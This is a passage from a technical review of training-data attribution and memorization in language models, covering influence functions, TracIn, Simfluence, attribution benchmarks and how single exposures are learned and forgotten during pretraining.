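where $L$ is the loss. A positive value means that the model predicts $q$ worse without $z$, so $z$ helped.

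Measuring this takes one extra training run per example, and the result is still mostly noise. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that this randomness obscures the effect of a single example when only two runs are compared.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them to study outliers, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is to change the weight of $z$ slightly and work out how the trained parameters would respond. Training minimizes the average loss $\bar L$, in which each example has a weight of $1/n$. If $z$ gets an additional weight $\varepsilon$, then at the new minimum

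$$\nabla \bar L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$$

As $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero, $\theta$ has to move as well to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives, at $\varepsilon = 0$,

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how each component of the average gradient changes with each parameter. It measures the curvature of the loss. Removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$, which shifts the parameters by $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the query's loss gives the estimate

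$$\Delta(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Most papers leave out the $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking. The query gradient describes which parameter changes would affect the query, and the example gradient describes which changes would lower the loss on the example. The inverse curvature converts the example gradient into a parameter change, which is large in directions where moving the parameters barely raises the loss on the rest of the data.

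The approximation can be close, as in a model with one parameter. Suppose the training data are ten numbers that average 5, and the model learns the number that minimizes the squared error, which is also 5. Removing an 8 leaves nine numbers that average 4.67, a shift of −0.33, while the influence function predicts a shift of −0.30.

The derivation is harder to apply to language models because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that neural networks usually meet neither condition. The standard remedy, called damping, is to add a constant to the curvature. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) found that small changes in this constant altered the scores a lot.

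For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers approximate it. K-FAC and a refinement called EK-FAC approximate each layer's curvature separately, using two smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses the gradients, then estimates curvature from how their components vary together. The methods that need the least compute ignore curvature and compare the two gradients directly. All of these methods still need a gradient for every training example they score.

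A different approach, TracIn, follows the model through training and does not assume that it reached a minimum. If the model takes a step on $z$ at time $t$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, its parameters change by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. For a small enough step, the loss on the query falls by

$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$$

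TracIn adds up these products over training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$$

The product inside the sum is the one that Kazdan and colleagues normalized to compare paraphrases and translations.

In practice the sum covers only a few saved checkpoints, and the model was probably training on something else at those moments, so the score describes steps on $z$ that the model could have taken. The score also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language models train with optimizers such as Adam that rescale each gradient. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) found in *Simfluence* that the loss curves TracIn predicted often had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale. With ten checkpoints, a billion-parameter model has ten billion gradient values for each training example, so most users compress the gradients or keep only those from one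 layer.

### Why repetition can lower influence

Suppose that a model has a 0.1 chance of learning a string from each copy, independently of the other copies. With $n$ copies, the model learns the string with probability $1-0.9^n$, and removing one copy lowers this probability by $0.1\times 0.9^{n-1}$.

| Copies | Chance that the model learns the string | Drop from removing one copy | Sum of the drops over all copies |
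|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.066 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

As the first section noted, leave-one-out effects understate the influence of duplicates. The effects of fifty copies add up to only 0.03, although removing all fifty would lower the probability by 0.995. A ranking by leave-one-out effect would put these copies near the bottom. According to Guu and colleagues, influence functions split the credit among redundant examples, so a hundred examples that teach something essential can all rank below one that teaches something trivial but unique.

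The original version of TracIn instead records how much the loss on the query fell each time the model trained on an example. In terms of probability, the first of the fifty copies adds 0.1 and the last adds 0.0006. These amounts sum to 0.995, but identical copies get very different scores because the model saw them at different times. Averaging over every possible order would give each copy 0.02. So the influence of one copy could reasonably be 0.0006, 0.02 or 0.1, depending on the question.

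The sum of leave-one-out effects can also be too large. If one document defines a code word and another uses it, the model may need both to answer a question. Removing either one then removes the whole effect, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to twice what the documents contributed together.

Group influence avoids this arithmetic by treating a set of examples as one unit and considering the effect of removing them all together. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes related examples as having a total effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. This happens even in the one-parameter model. Suppose five of the ten numbers are 8s and the other five average 2. Removing all the 8s moves the average from 5 to 2, a shift of −3. The shifts from removing each 8 separately add up to only −1.67, and the five influence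 estimates add up to −1.5. The estimates assume that the remaining data resists changes to the parameter as strongly as the full data did, but removing the group halves that resistance.

Kandpal and colleagues measured a group effect by deleting every document that matched a set of trivia questions and retraining the model. Group influence is difficult to measure because researchers have to choose which documents to group, and a corpus contains far too many possible groups to test.

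### Memorization that falls as copies increase

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of single documents by retraining at scale. For each of three text collections, they took about 2 million documents and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 of these models and absent from the other 300. Its counterfactual memorization score is

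$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{mean accuracy on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{mean accuracy on } x \text{ without it}$$

where accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. The same 400 models provide scores for all the documents, and the averaging removes most of the noise. Rankings from two separate sets of models agreed closely once each set had about 100 models.

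In a collection of news articles, about 38,000 documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39). In contrast, experiments that tested whether models could recite text found that more copies increased memorization.

Both findings can be true of the same model. If a document has ten near-duplicates, the chance that a random quarter of the collection contains none of them is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. Nearly all the models trained "without" the document had trained on something almost identical. These models also predicted the document well, so the difference between the two averages was small. The score measures how much the model depends on this one document, so it can be low even when a recitation test shows that the model has memorized the text.

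The size of the score also depends on the sampling. In the example with fifty copies, each of the other 49 would be present a quarter of the time, so removing one copy would lower the chance of learning by $0.1\times 0.975^{49}$, or about 0.029. That is about fifty times the leave-one-out effect of 0.0006, even though the copies and the learning process are the same, because a copy matters more when most of its duplicates are missing.

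These were small models trained for 60 passes over their data, so the scores probably don't carry over to large models trained for one pass. The effect of duplicates on the score should still carry over, because it follows from the score's definition.

### Simulating a training run

Guu and colleagues dropped the assumption that influences add up. Their method, Simfluence, learns from past training runs to predict what the loss on a query would be after every step of a new run. If the model trains on the batch $c_t$ at step $t$, the predicted loss is

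$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t)$$

Each training example contributes one number to $\alpha$, which multiplies the current loss, and one to $\beta$, which is added to it. TracIn and influence functions correspond to the case where $\alpha$ is always 1.

Multiplying the effects accounts for redundancy. If the loss starts at 100 and two examples each halve it, the first lowers it by 50 and the second by 25, whichever order they come in. If fifty copies each cut the loss by 10%, the final loss is 0.5% of the original. Removing one copy raises that to 0.6%, and removing all of them raises it to 100%. A single number per copy therefore gives both the tiny effect of removing one and the large effect of removing all. The equation is still a simplification. It treats an example as halving the loss whether the earlier progress came from a near-duplicate or from something unrelated, and it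 can't represent a document that is useful only after the language model has seen another one.

To test the method, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model 32 times on different selections of 64 examples from a pool of 100. They fitted the simulator on 20 runs, tuned it on two and predicted the other ten. This table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual final losses on two reasoning tasks.

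| Method | Choosing plausible causes and effects | Judging whether one sentence implies another |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn with gradients from every step | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Measured loss changes, added up | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Simfluence | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The first two methods both add up separate effects, so the gap between them comes from using gradients to approximate the change in loss. The further improvement comes from letting an example's effect depend on the current loss. Both sources of error were large here, and correcting for redundancy alone would not have fixed the gradient scores.

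Simfluence did less well when all the parameters of a different model were trained, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.57. It also needs many training runs and a separate simulator for each query, which rules it out for pretraining. For a small fine-tuning set, though, it can be used to estimate the effects of different doses, such as what would happen if an example appeared ten times.

### The dispute over leave-one-out retraining

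Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect, but K and Søgaard argue against judging these estimates by comparison with real retraining. They trained small image classifiers on about a thousand handwritten characters, measured the leave-one-out effect of every training image, then repeated the process from different random starting parameters. On digits, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.04. It was 0.11 when only the order of the data changed and 0.15 when only the batch size changed. On letters, all three correlations were below 0.02.

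Their explanation is that an example's effect depends on the state of the model when the example arrives and on which other examples are present. Removing one example changes every later state, so the final difference in loss isn't the effect of that example alone. They propose averaging scores over several trained models and judging the scores by whether they can find deliberately poisoned examples. Averaged TracIn did best on that test. The scores that changed least between runs did worst, so stability alone was a poor guide to quality.

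This is a good argument against comparing scores with a single pair of runs, but a weaker one against retraining in general. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, and removing one image in a thousand probably changed so little that the measured differences were mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues solved the same problem by averaging over hundreds of models. Removing larger groups also makes the effect easier to see.

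Defenders of influence functions also reply that the scores estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Juhan Bae and colleagues showing that damping and incomplete training move the target away from that effect. This would explain a poor match with retraining without implying that the scores are meaningless. But whether a document caused an output is a counterfactual question, so other tests must show that a score estimating another quantity is useful for answering it.

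### Finding examples that a behavior depends on

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model needed. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without any sentences that had that property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those items, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. The models were similar to GPT-2 and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

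Each training sentence was ranked by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. The subtraction removes influence that comes from the topic and vocabulary the two test sentences share. The results below are from the best method for each property.

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
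| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

They compared these methods with BM25, a standard formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", probably because the two test sentences differ in exactly the word that defines the property. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the rest. It did poorly on facts largely because of the subtraction, and improved substantially when the ranking used only the correct sentence.

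Many of the highest-ranked sentences without the property had a related construction, so they weren't necessarily mistakes. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself". Of the top sentences that K-FAC found for facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% named both the subject and the answer, and 66% named only one. The experiment can't determine whether the sentences with only one name mattered, because the filter had removed many of them along with the sentences that named both.

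Ground truth was also hard to establish for the facts. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the facts it had a fair chance to learn right, and removing the matching sentences lowered that accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The model could still get most of those facts right without the sentences, and only 261 facts met the condition for the influence test.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, then asked about each function in a format the documents never used. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they checked how many of those documents ranked in the top $N$. The documents were each worded differently, so $N$ counts distinct documents.

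The responsible documents were harder to find when there were more documents per fact. TRAK, a method that compresses gradients, recovered a share of about 0.9 with 1 document per fact but below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. BM25 did well at every level because each function had a distinctive name. When the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions, TRAK's score dropped to nearly zero.

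Much of this failure came from the choice of loss. The gradient of the usual loss, $-\ln p$, is related to the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by

$$\nabla(-\ln p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1-p$ halves the gradient when the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, and cuts it to a hundredth at 0.99. Once the model has learned a fact thoroughly, the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the document's score, while irrelevant tokens that are harder to predict still contribute. This is a separate reason for repetition to lower influence, because the better the model has learned from an exposure, the smaller that exposure's gradient is at the end of training.

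Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In a test with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents in the same format, a simple comparison of gradients went from recovering 1% of the right documents to all of them. Across six methods and all settings, the two changes together raised the recovered share by 35 to 72 percentage points. The earlier failures may therefore reflect the methods rather than a lack of information in the gradients, so a low score from a standard method is weak evidence that a document had no effect.

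### Comparison with simpler methods

An influence method could be useful even if it fails to estimate causal effects. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested influence methods on the practical tasks of choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. It also tested alternatives that need less computation, such as BM25 and a comparison of the model's internal states on two texts. The results below are for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. LESS is a gradient method that accounts for how the optimizer rescales gradients.

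| Task | BM25 | Similar internal states | Similar gradients | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU after fine-tuning on the selected data | 59.5% | 61.2% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| Finding unsafe examples | not tested | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Finding unsafe examples among similar safe ones | not tested | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of supporting texts in the top 50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

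The scores in the two middle rows combine precision and coverage, with a maximum of 1. On MMLU, three random selections scored between 59.4% and 60.9%, so neither gradient method did better than random selection, despite using about 11 times as much compute. In pretraining, selecting data by gradient similarity raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 46.7% to 47.6%. Selecting data with a small classifier trained to recognize educational text gave 47.7% with a fraction of the compute.

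The drop between the second and third rows came from adding conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. These conversations closely resemble the unsafe examples, and the influence methods often flagged them. WildGuard, a model trained specifically to recognize unsafe text, scored 0.83 without the refusals and 0.82 with them.

The gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues argue that earlier tests favored BM25 because the supporting documents shared so many words with the query. To reduce this overlap, they replaced names in the training texts with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The gradient methods then beat BM25 for models of 1 billion parameters. At 8 billion, comparing internal states did as well as the best gradient method. Jiao and colleagues' objection to the earlier tests is fair, although real documents that state a fact usually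 share words with a question about it.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used a different test. They had a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts write a text, then updated the model once on the training passage that each method ranked highest. Updating on BM25's choice changed the probability of the text by an average of 159%, compared with 4% for TrackStar's choice and 2% for a random passage. However, they ran TrackStar without the query-dependent part of its curvature correction. The test also measures the effect of one more exposure on the finished model, which favors passages that share words with the query. A passage could score high even if the model had already learned the same thing from fifty others.

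Different methods also disagree with each other. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models separately on five datasets. The methods used gradients, internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. Rankings from gradients and rankings from embeddings were practically uncorrelated. The study also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. These predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods used the same kind of information. Which documents count as the most influential therefore depends heavily on the method. The study didn't retrain any models, so it can't show which method was closer to the truth.

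### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting influential examples

Some of the best evidence for influence scores comes from removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. Yu and colleagues did this on an existing fact-tracing dataset and measured how much the model's accuracy on the facts fell. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The researchers repeated the retraining with eight random seeds, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

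Jiao and colleagues also report that a model became safer after they retrained it without the 30 examples that LESS flagged most strongly. Berdoz and colleagues ran a smaller check on four texts written by a model trained on literature. They removed between 20 and 100 of the highest-ranked passages and retrained the model. Removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the loss on the four texts the most. Their method reverses the usual calculation by briefly training the model toward and away from the query, then looking for training passages whose loss changes. This makes sense because swapping the query and the training example leaves the product in the influence formula unchanged.

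Removal was much less effective for a general behavior. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of examples scored most helpful and the 2.5% scored most harmful, then deleted each set or doubled its weight. Across four models, the results were inconsistent, often no better than changing random examples and sometimes the opposite of the prediction. Varying the weight didn't produce a regular dose-response curve either.

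They then kept the same prompts and rewrote the answers, which had a large effect. They ran the same comparison on refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Without any changes to the data, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to help refusal | Predicted to harm refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
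| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Contrary to the prediction, doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it. Rewriting answers to comply had a much larger effect when done to the influential examples than to random ones.

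Luo and colleagues take this as a defense of influence scores, which they say identify where changing the data would matter, even if reweighting doesn't show it. Selecting examples by influence did not always beat random selection. On another test of harmful requests, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the model's score to 0.346, nearly the same as the 0.334 from rewriting the supposedly helpful ones. Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse also made the model turn down many more harmless requests.

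An influence function predicts the effect of giving an example's existing answer more or less weight, and that prediction failed here. Rewriting the answer tests something different, because a new answer has a new gradient. Redundancy may explain part of the failure, since a fine-tuning set contains many examples that teach a model when to refuse, and the remaining ones could make up for the deleted 2.5%. Deletion may have worked better in the fact-tracing experiments because they had a limited number of documents to remove.

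### What influence adds to counts

Influence is most informative for comparing documents with the same exposure count. Most of the news articles that Zhang and colleagues studied had no near-duplicate, so the model trained on each of them the same number of times, but their memorization scores varied widely. Training on one press release in capital letters raised next-token accuracy on it by 65 percentage points, while 85% of the articles never scored above 20 points. Scores were highest for texts of intermediate difficulty. A model can predict easy text without having seen it, and the models failed to learn the hardest text even after 60 passes.

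Influence can also identify sources that a counting rule would exclude. A search for "himself" would miss a sentence about a boy hurting his knee. Writing style is even harder to search for, because several similar authors can contribute to a style without sharing any particular phrase. When Berdoz and colleagues had a model continue passages from novels, one update on the 20 passages chosen by their reversed method changed the probability of the text by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25's choices and 43% for random ones.

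A count has no sign, so it can't distinguish examples that support a behavior from examples that work against it. In one example that Luo and colleagues' method scored as harmful, the assistant confidently answers a question about whether two obscure pieces of music are similar. A count of cases where an assistant admits that it doesn't know would omit this example, even though the example teaches the model to answer when it perhaps shouldn't.

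When material has many copies or paraphrases, counts are a better starting point than influence scores, because standard influence scores shrink as exposure grows. Influence scores can still help find documents that may belong together, including some that searches would miss. A counterfactual training run without the whole group can then test whether the model depended on those documents.

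## Whether what was learned is retained

A model keeps training after each exposure, and later updates can undo what it learned. The Hubble models memorized texts that appeared only in the last quarter of training, but not texts that appeared only in the first. Repetition counts, document counts and token shares miss this difference because they are computed over the whole run, so shuffling the corpus doesn't change them. Gradient influence computed from the finished model doesn't reflect the order either.

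### Forgetting curves

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured retention after each update. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the pretraining batches of partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Of these passages, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical wording, and 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 updates between exposures. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary text for another 1,500 updates.

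The researchers tracked the log-probability that the model gave to the last few words of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some combined facts from several parts of it. The log-probability jumped within 50 updates of each exposure and then fell, but usually not all the way, so the gains from repeated exposures accumulated. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion.

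To describe the fall, let $R(t)$ be the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ updates after the last peak. It is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it started. The measurements lay close to

$$R(t) = R_1 - a\log_{10} t$$

where $R_1$ is a fitted constant. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although a true power law would never reach zero. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, $a$ was 0.25 for sentences from passages repeated word for word. The model therefore lost a quarter of its original gain between updates 10 and 100, and another quarter between updates 100 and 1,000. *FOREVER* (2026) reports a similar slowdown in fine-tuning. When a small Qwen3 model moved on to new tasks, its loss on the earlier ones rose about seven times as fast at first as it did later.

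Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases did, even on reworded test sentences, but their effect faded faster. By update 2,000, the gains from the two were similar. An experimenter who tested the model right after the last exposure would have concluded that identical copies work better.

How much repetition improves retention also depends on what the model has learned before. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, taught models 23 kinds of fact in turn, such as people's native languages and products' manufacturers, then repeated the whole cycle several times. Models that started from random parameters forgot each kind as soon as training moved to the next, and further cycles hardly helped. Pretrained models of the same size on the same schedule also forgot at first, but they retained more with each cycle and eventually kept nearly everything.

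### Returning before the trace is gone

If a fact reappears in training only after the model has lost everything it gained from the previous exposure, the gains never accumulate. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the fitted line to zero.

With the usual 2,048 sequences per batch, the line for repeated passages reached zero after about 105 billion tokens. With 128 sequences per batch, it reached zero after about 2.8 billion. Most of the larger batch's apparent protection against forgetting is arithmetic, because an update with the smaller batch covers only a sixteenth as many tokens. Counted in updates, the thresholds are about 25,000 and 11,000. Both are far beyond the 1,500 updates the researchers observed, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The small-batch runs also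 restarted the optimizer, which made their first updates unstable.

The threshold connects repetition count to token share. If a text of $\ell$ tokens appears $n$ times in $D$ training tokens, the average interval between appearances is

$$\frac{D}{n} = \frac{\ell}{s}$$

where $s$ is its token share. For texts of equal length, a fixed share therefore means a fixed interval, while a fixed count means an interval that grows with the corpus.

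With 64 copies, the made-up 200-token biography from the first section appears every 1.6 billion tokens on average in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and every 7.8 billion in a corpus of 500 billion. If the threshold is 2.8 billion tokens, the gains accumulate in the smaller corpus but mostly vanish between copies in the larger one. Using 320 copies in the larger corpus would bring its average interval back to 1.6 billion tokens. If the threshold is 105 billion, the average interval is well below it in both corpora. The cutoff is not sharp when copies are placed at random, because about 30% of the intervals in the larger corpus would still be shorter than 2.8 billion tokens.

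Even below the threshold, forgetting limits how much a model can accumulate. Suppose every exposure adds the same gain, the gains add up, and each fades as $1 - 0.25\log_{10} t$, which reaches zero after 10,000 updates. After a long run, the total gain left just before the next exposure is as follows.

| Updates between exposures | Accumulated gain, in units of one exposure |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 |
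| 5,000 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10.5 |

The accumulated gain stops growing after 10,000 updates, because from then on each new exposure only replaces an old one that has faded completely. Further training keeps raising the repetition count but not the gain, which now depends only on how often the text comes back. In a run much shorter than 10,000 updates, little has faded completely, so the gain still depends on the count.

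Forgetting between appearances could also explain why Gu and colleagues' smallest model never learned its biographies at a 20% share, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. The appearances were about 170 million tokens apart, far less than the thresholds estimated for OLMo, but a gain can level off well above zero and still be too small for the model to state the fact. The knapsack argument instead attributes the result to competition for capacity, in which case removing other facts should help even if the interval stays the same. If forgetting is the cause, the interval should matter more than the number of facts.

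One recent result favors forgetting over limited capacity as the reason models fail to retain what they learned. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer a search query with a code that identifies one web page. In experiments with up to 32 million pages, what a model retained about a query and its page depended on how often and how late in training it had seen them, not on how many other pairs it had to store. However, fine-tuning on short codes is quite different from pretraining on text, and the models may have had spare capacity.

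### One exposure among 50 billion tokens

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most precise measurement of what a model retains from a single exposure. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. In this stage, the model trains on another 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, had published its own run of the stage, including the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues used the same data in the same order, apart from the documents they inserted, so the published model served as the counterfactual run.

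They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar lengths and pre-experiment losses. A coin flip decided which one went into training. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens.

For each inserted document, the researchers calculated how much better their model predicted it than the published model did, then subtracted the same figure for its partner, which was left out. The main analysis used 4,832 pairs whose inserted documents appeared once and shared no long passages with the earlier training data. One exposure improved prediction by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, raising the probability of a typical token by about 2%. Prediction improved more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85% of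 the pairs.

The average is precise, with a standard error of 0.0004, but the effect varied a lot between documents. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of the documents left out of training, comparing with the published model identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training. But 13 pairs together were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side. A repetition count of 1 therefore predicts the average trace well, but it is a poor predictor of the trace left by any particular document.

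More copies raised the effect in almost exact proportion. These are the results for scientific papers.

| Copies | Improvement (nats per token) | Improvement per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 |

The line must eventually bend because the loss can't fall below zero, but no bend is visible up to 32 copies. The groups with several copies were small, with about 100 pairs for each count up to 16 and 40 pairs for 32.

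Spacing made little difference over this range. The improvement was 0.0757 nats per token when four copies of a paper all fell within 1% of the run, and 0.0802 when they were spread across it. This supports the assumption that gains add up, at least for loss and for intervals well below the threshold.

### Why early and late documents ended up equal

At the end of training, it hardly mattered when a document had appeared. Among documents inserted in the first 90% of the run, one inserted 18,000 updates after another ended only about 0.006 nats per token ahead. This might suggest that the model forgets nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

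Banaei and colleagues measured every document at 24 points during training. The model's improvement on a document was zero until the document appeared, then jumped, and then decayed.

| When the document appeared | Highest measured improvement | Share left at the end | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

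The learning rate was high when the model trained on early documents, so they left a large trace, but the long training that followed erased most of it. Late documents left a small trace, and little training followed to erase it. These two differences nearly cancel, but Banaei and colleagues point out that this depends on the learning-rate schedule, so a different schedule could favor early or late documents. For example, the best position in training for Schwarzschild and colleagues' canaries reversed when the schedule changed.

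The true losses were larger than the table shows. Measurements were 1,000 updates apart, so the first measurement after an exposure came about 500 updates later on average, when part of the gain had already been lost. This delay may also be why the measured peaks differ only by a factor of four, although the learning rate was about ten times as high for the early documents.

Across all positions, 68% of the peak gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Roughly half of the original gain was therefore lost per tenfold increase in time, about twice the rate that Chang and colleagues found. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models, batch sizes and learning rates and measured different parts of the text.

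### Traces after post-training and in related documents

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the complete official post-training procedure for OLMo 2. The average improvement fell to 70% of its earlier value after fine-tuning on example answers, rose to 90% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and was 89% after the final reinforcement learning. The recovery in the second step shows that the drop in the first was not entirely due to forgetting.

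However, the average effect persisted much better than the ranking of documents. A pair's effect before post-training had a correlation of only 0.32 with its effect afterward. Measuring the model before post-training therefore reveals little about what a released chatbot retained of one particular text.

The average may have survived because post-training was mild. The learning rates of all the updates sum to about 0.89 for the last stage of pretraining and 0.20 for the fine-tuning on example answers. The later steps add very little because their learning rates were at least ten times lower still.

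Inserting the documents also improved the model's predictions of documents that stayed out of training. Predictions of scientific papers improved by 0.042 nats per token, almost twice the gain from including a paper itself in the data. The improvement was 0.011 for Wikipedia pages and 0.007 for posts from question-and-answer sites. The model probably got better at scientific papers in general, because they made up 90% of the inserted tokens. Banaei and colleagues could not rule out that small technical differences between the two runs contributed to these improvements.

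The improvement for a paper that was in training had two parts, about 0.023 from the paper itself and 0.042 from the others. A repetition count or document count for the paper would leave out the second part. Anyone comparing the two models without the held-out partners would attribute both parts to the paper, and more data wouldn't reduce this error. In a simulated test that used posts from question-and-answer sites as the comparison documents, 13 papers that were never in training looked like training data more than 99.9% of the time.

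### One passage in 32 small models

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, followed a single exposure from early in pretraining to the end. They trained 32 models, one for each combination of eight random seeds and four conditions. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at update 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate was at its peak. The replacement contained a 194-token passage about a real musician who appears four times in the corpus, a 194-token passage about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth condition left the batch unchanged. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that update.

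Fifty updates later, the models that had trained on a passage predicted it better than the models that had trained on the other passage. The difference was 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 nats for the musician, in the same direction for all eight seeds. At the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, neither distinguishable from zero.

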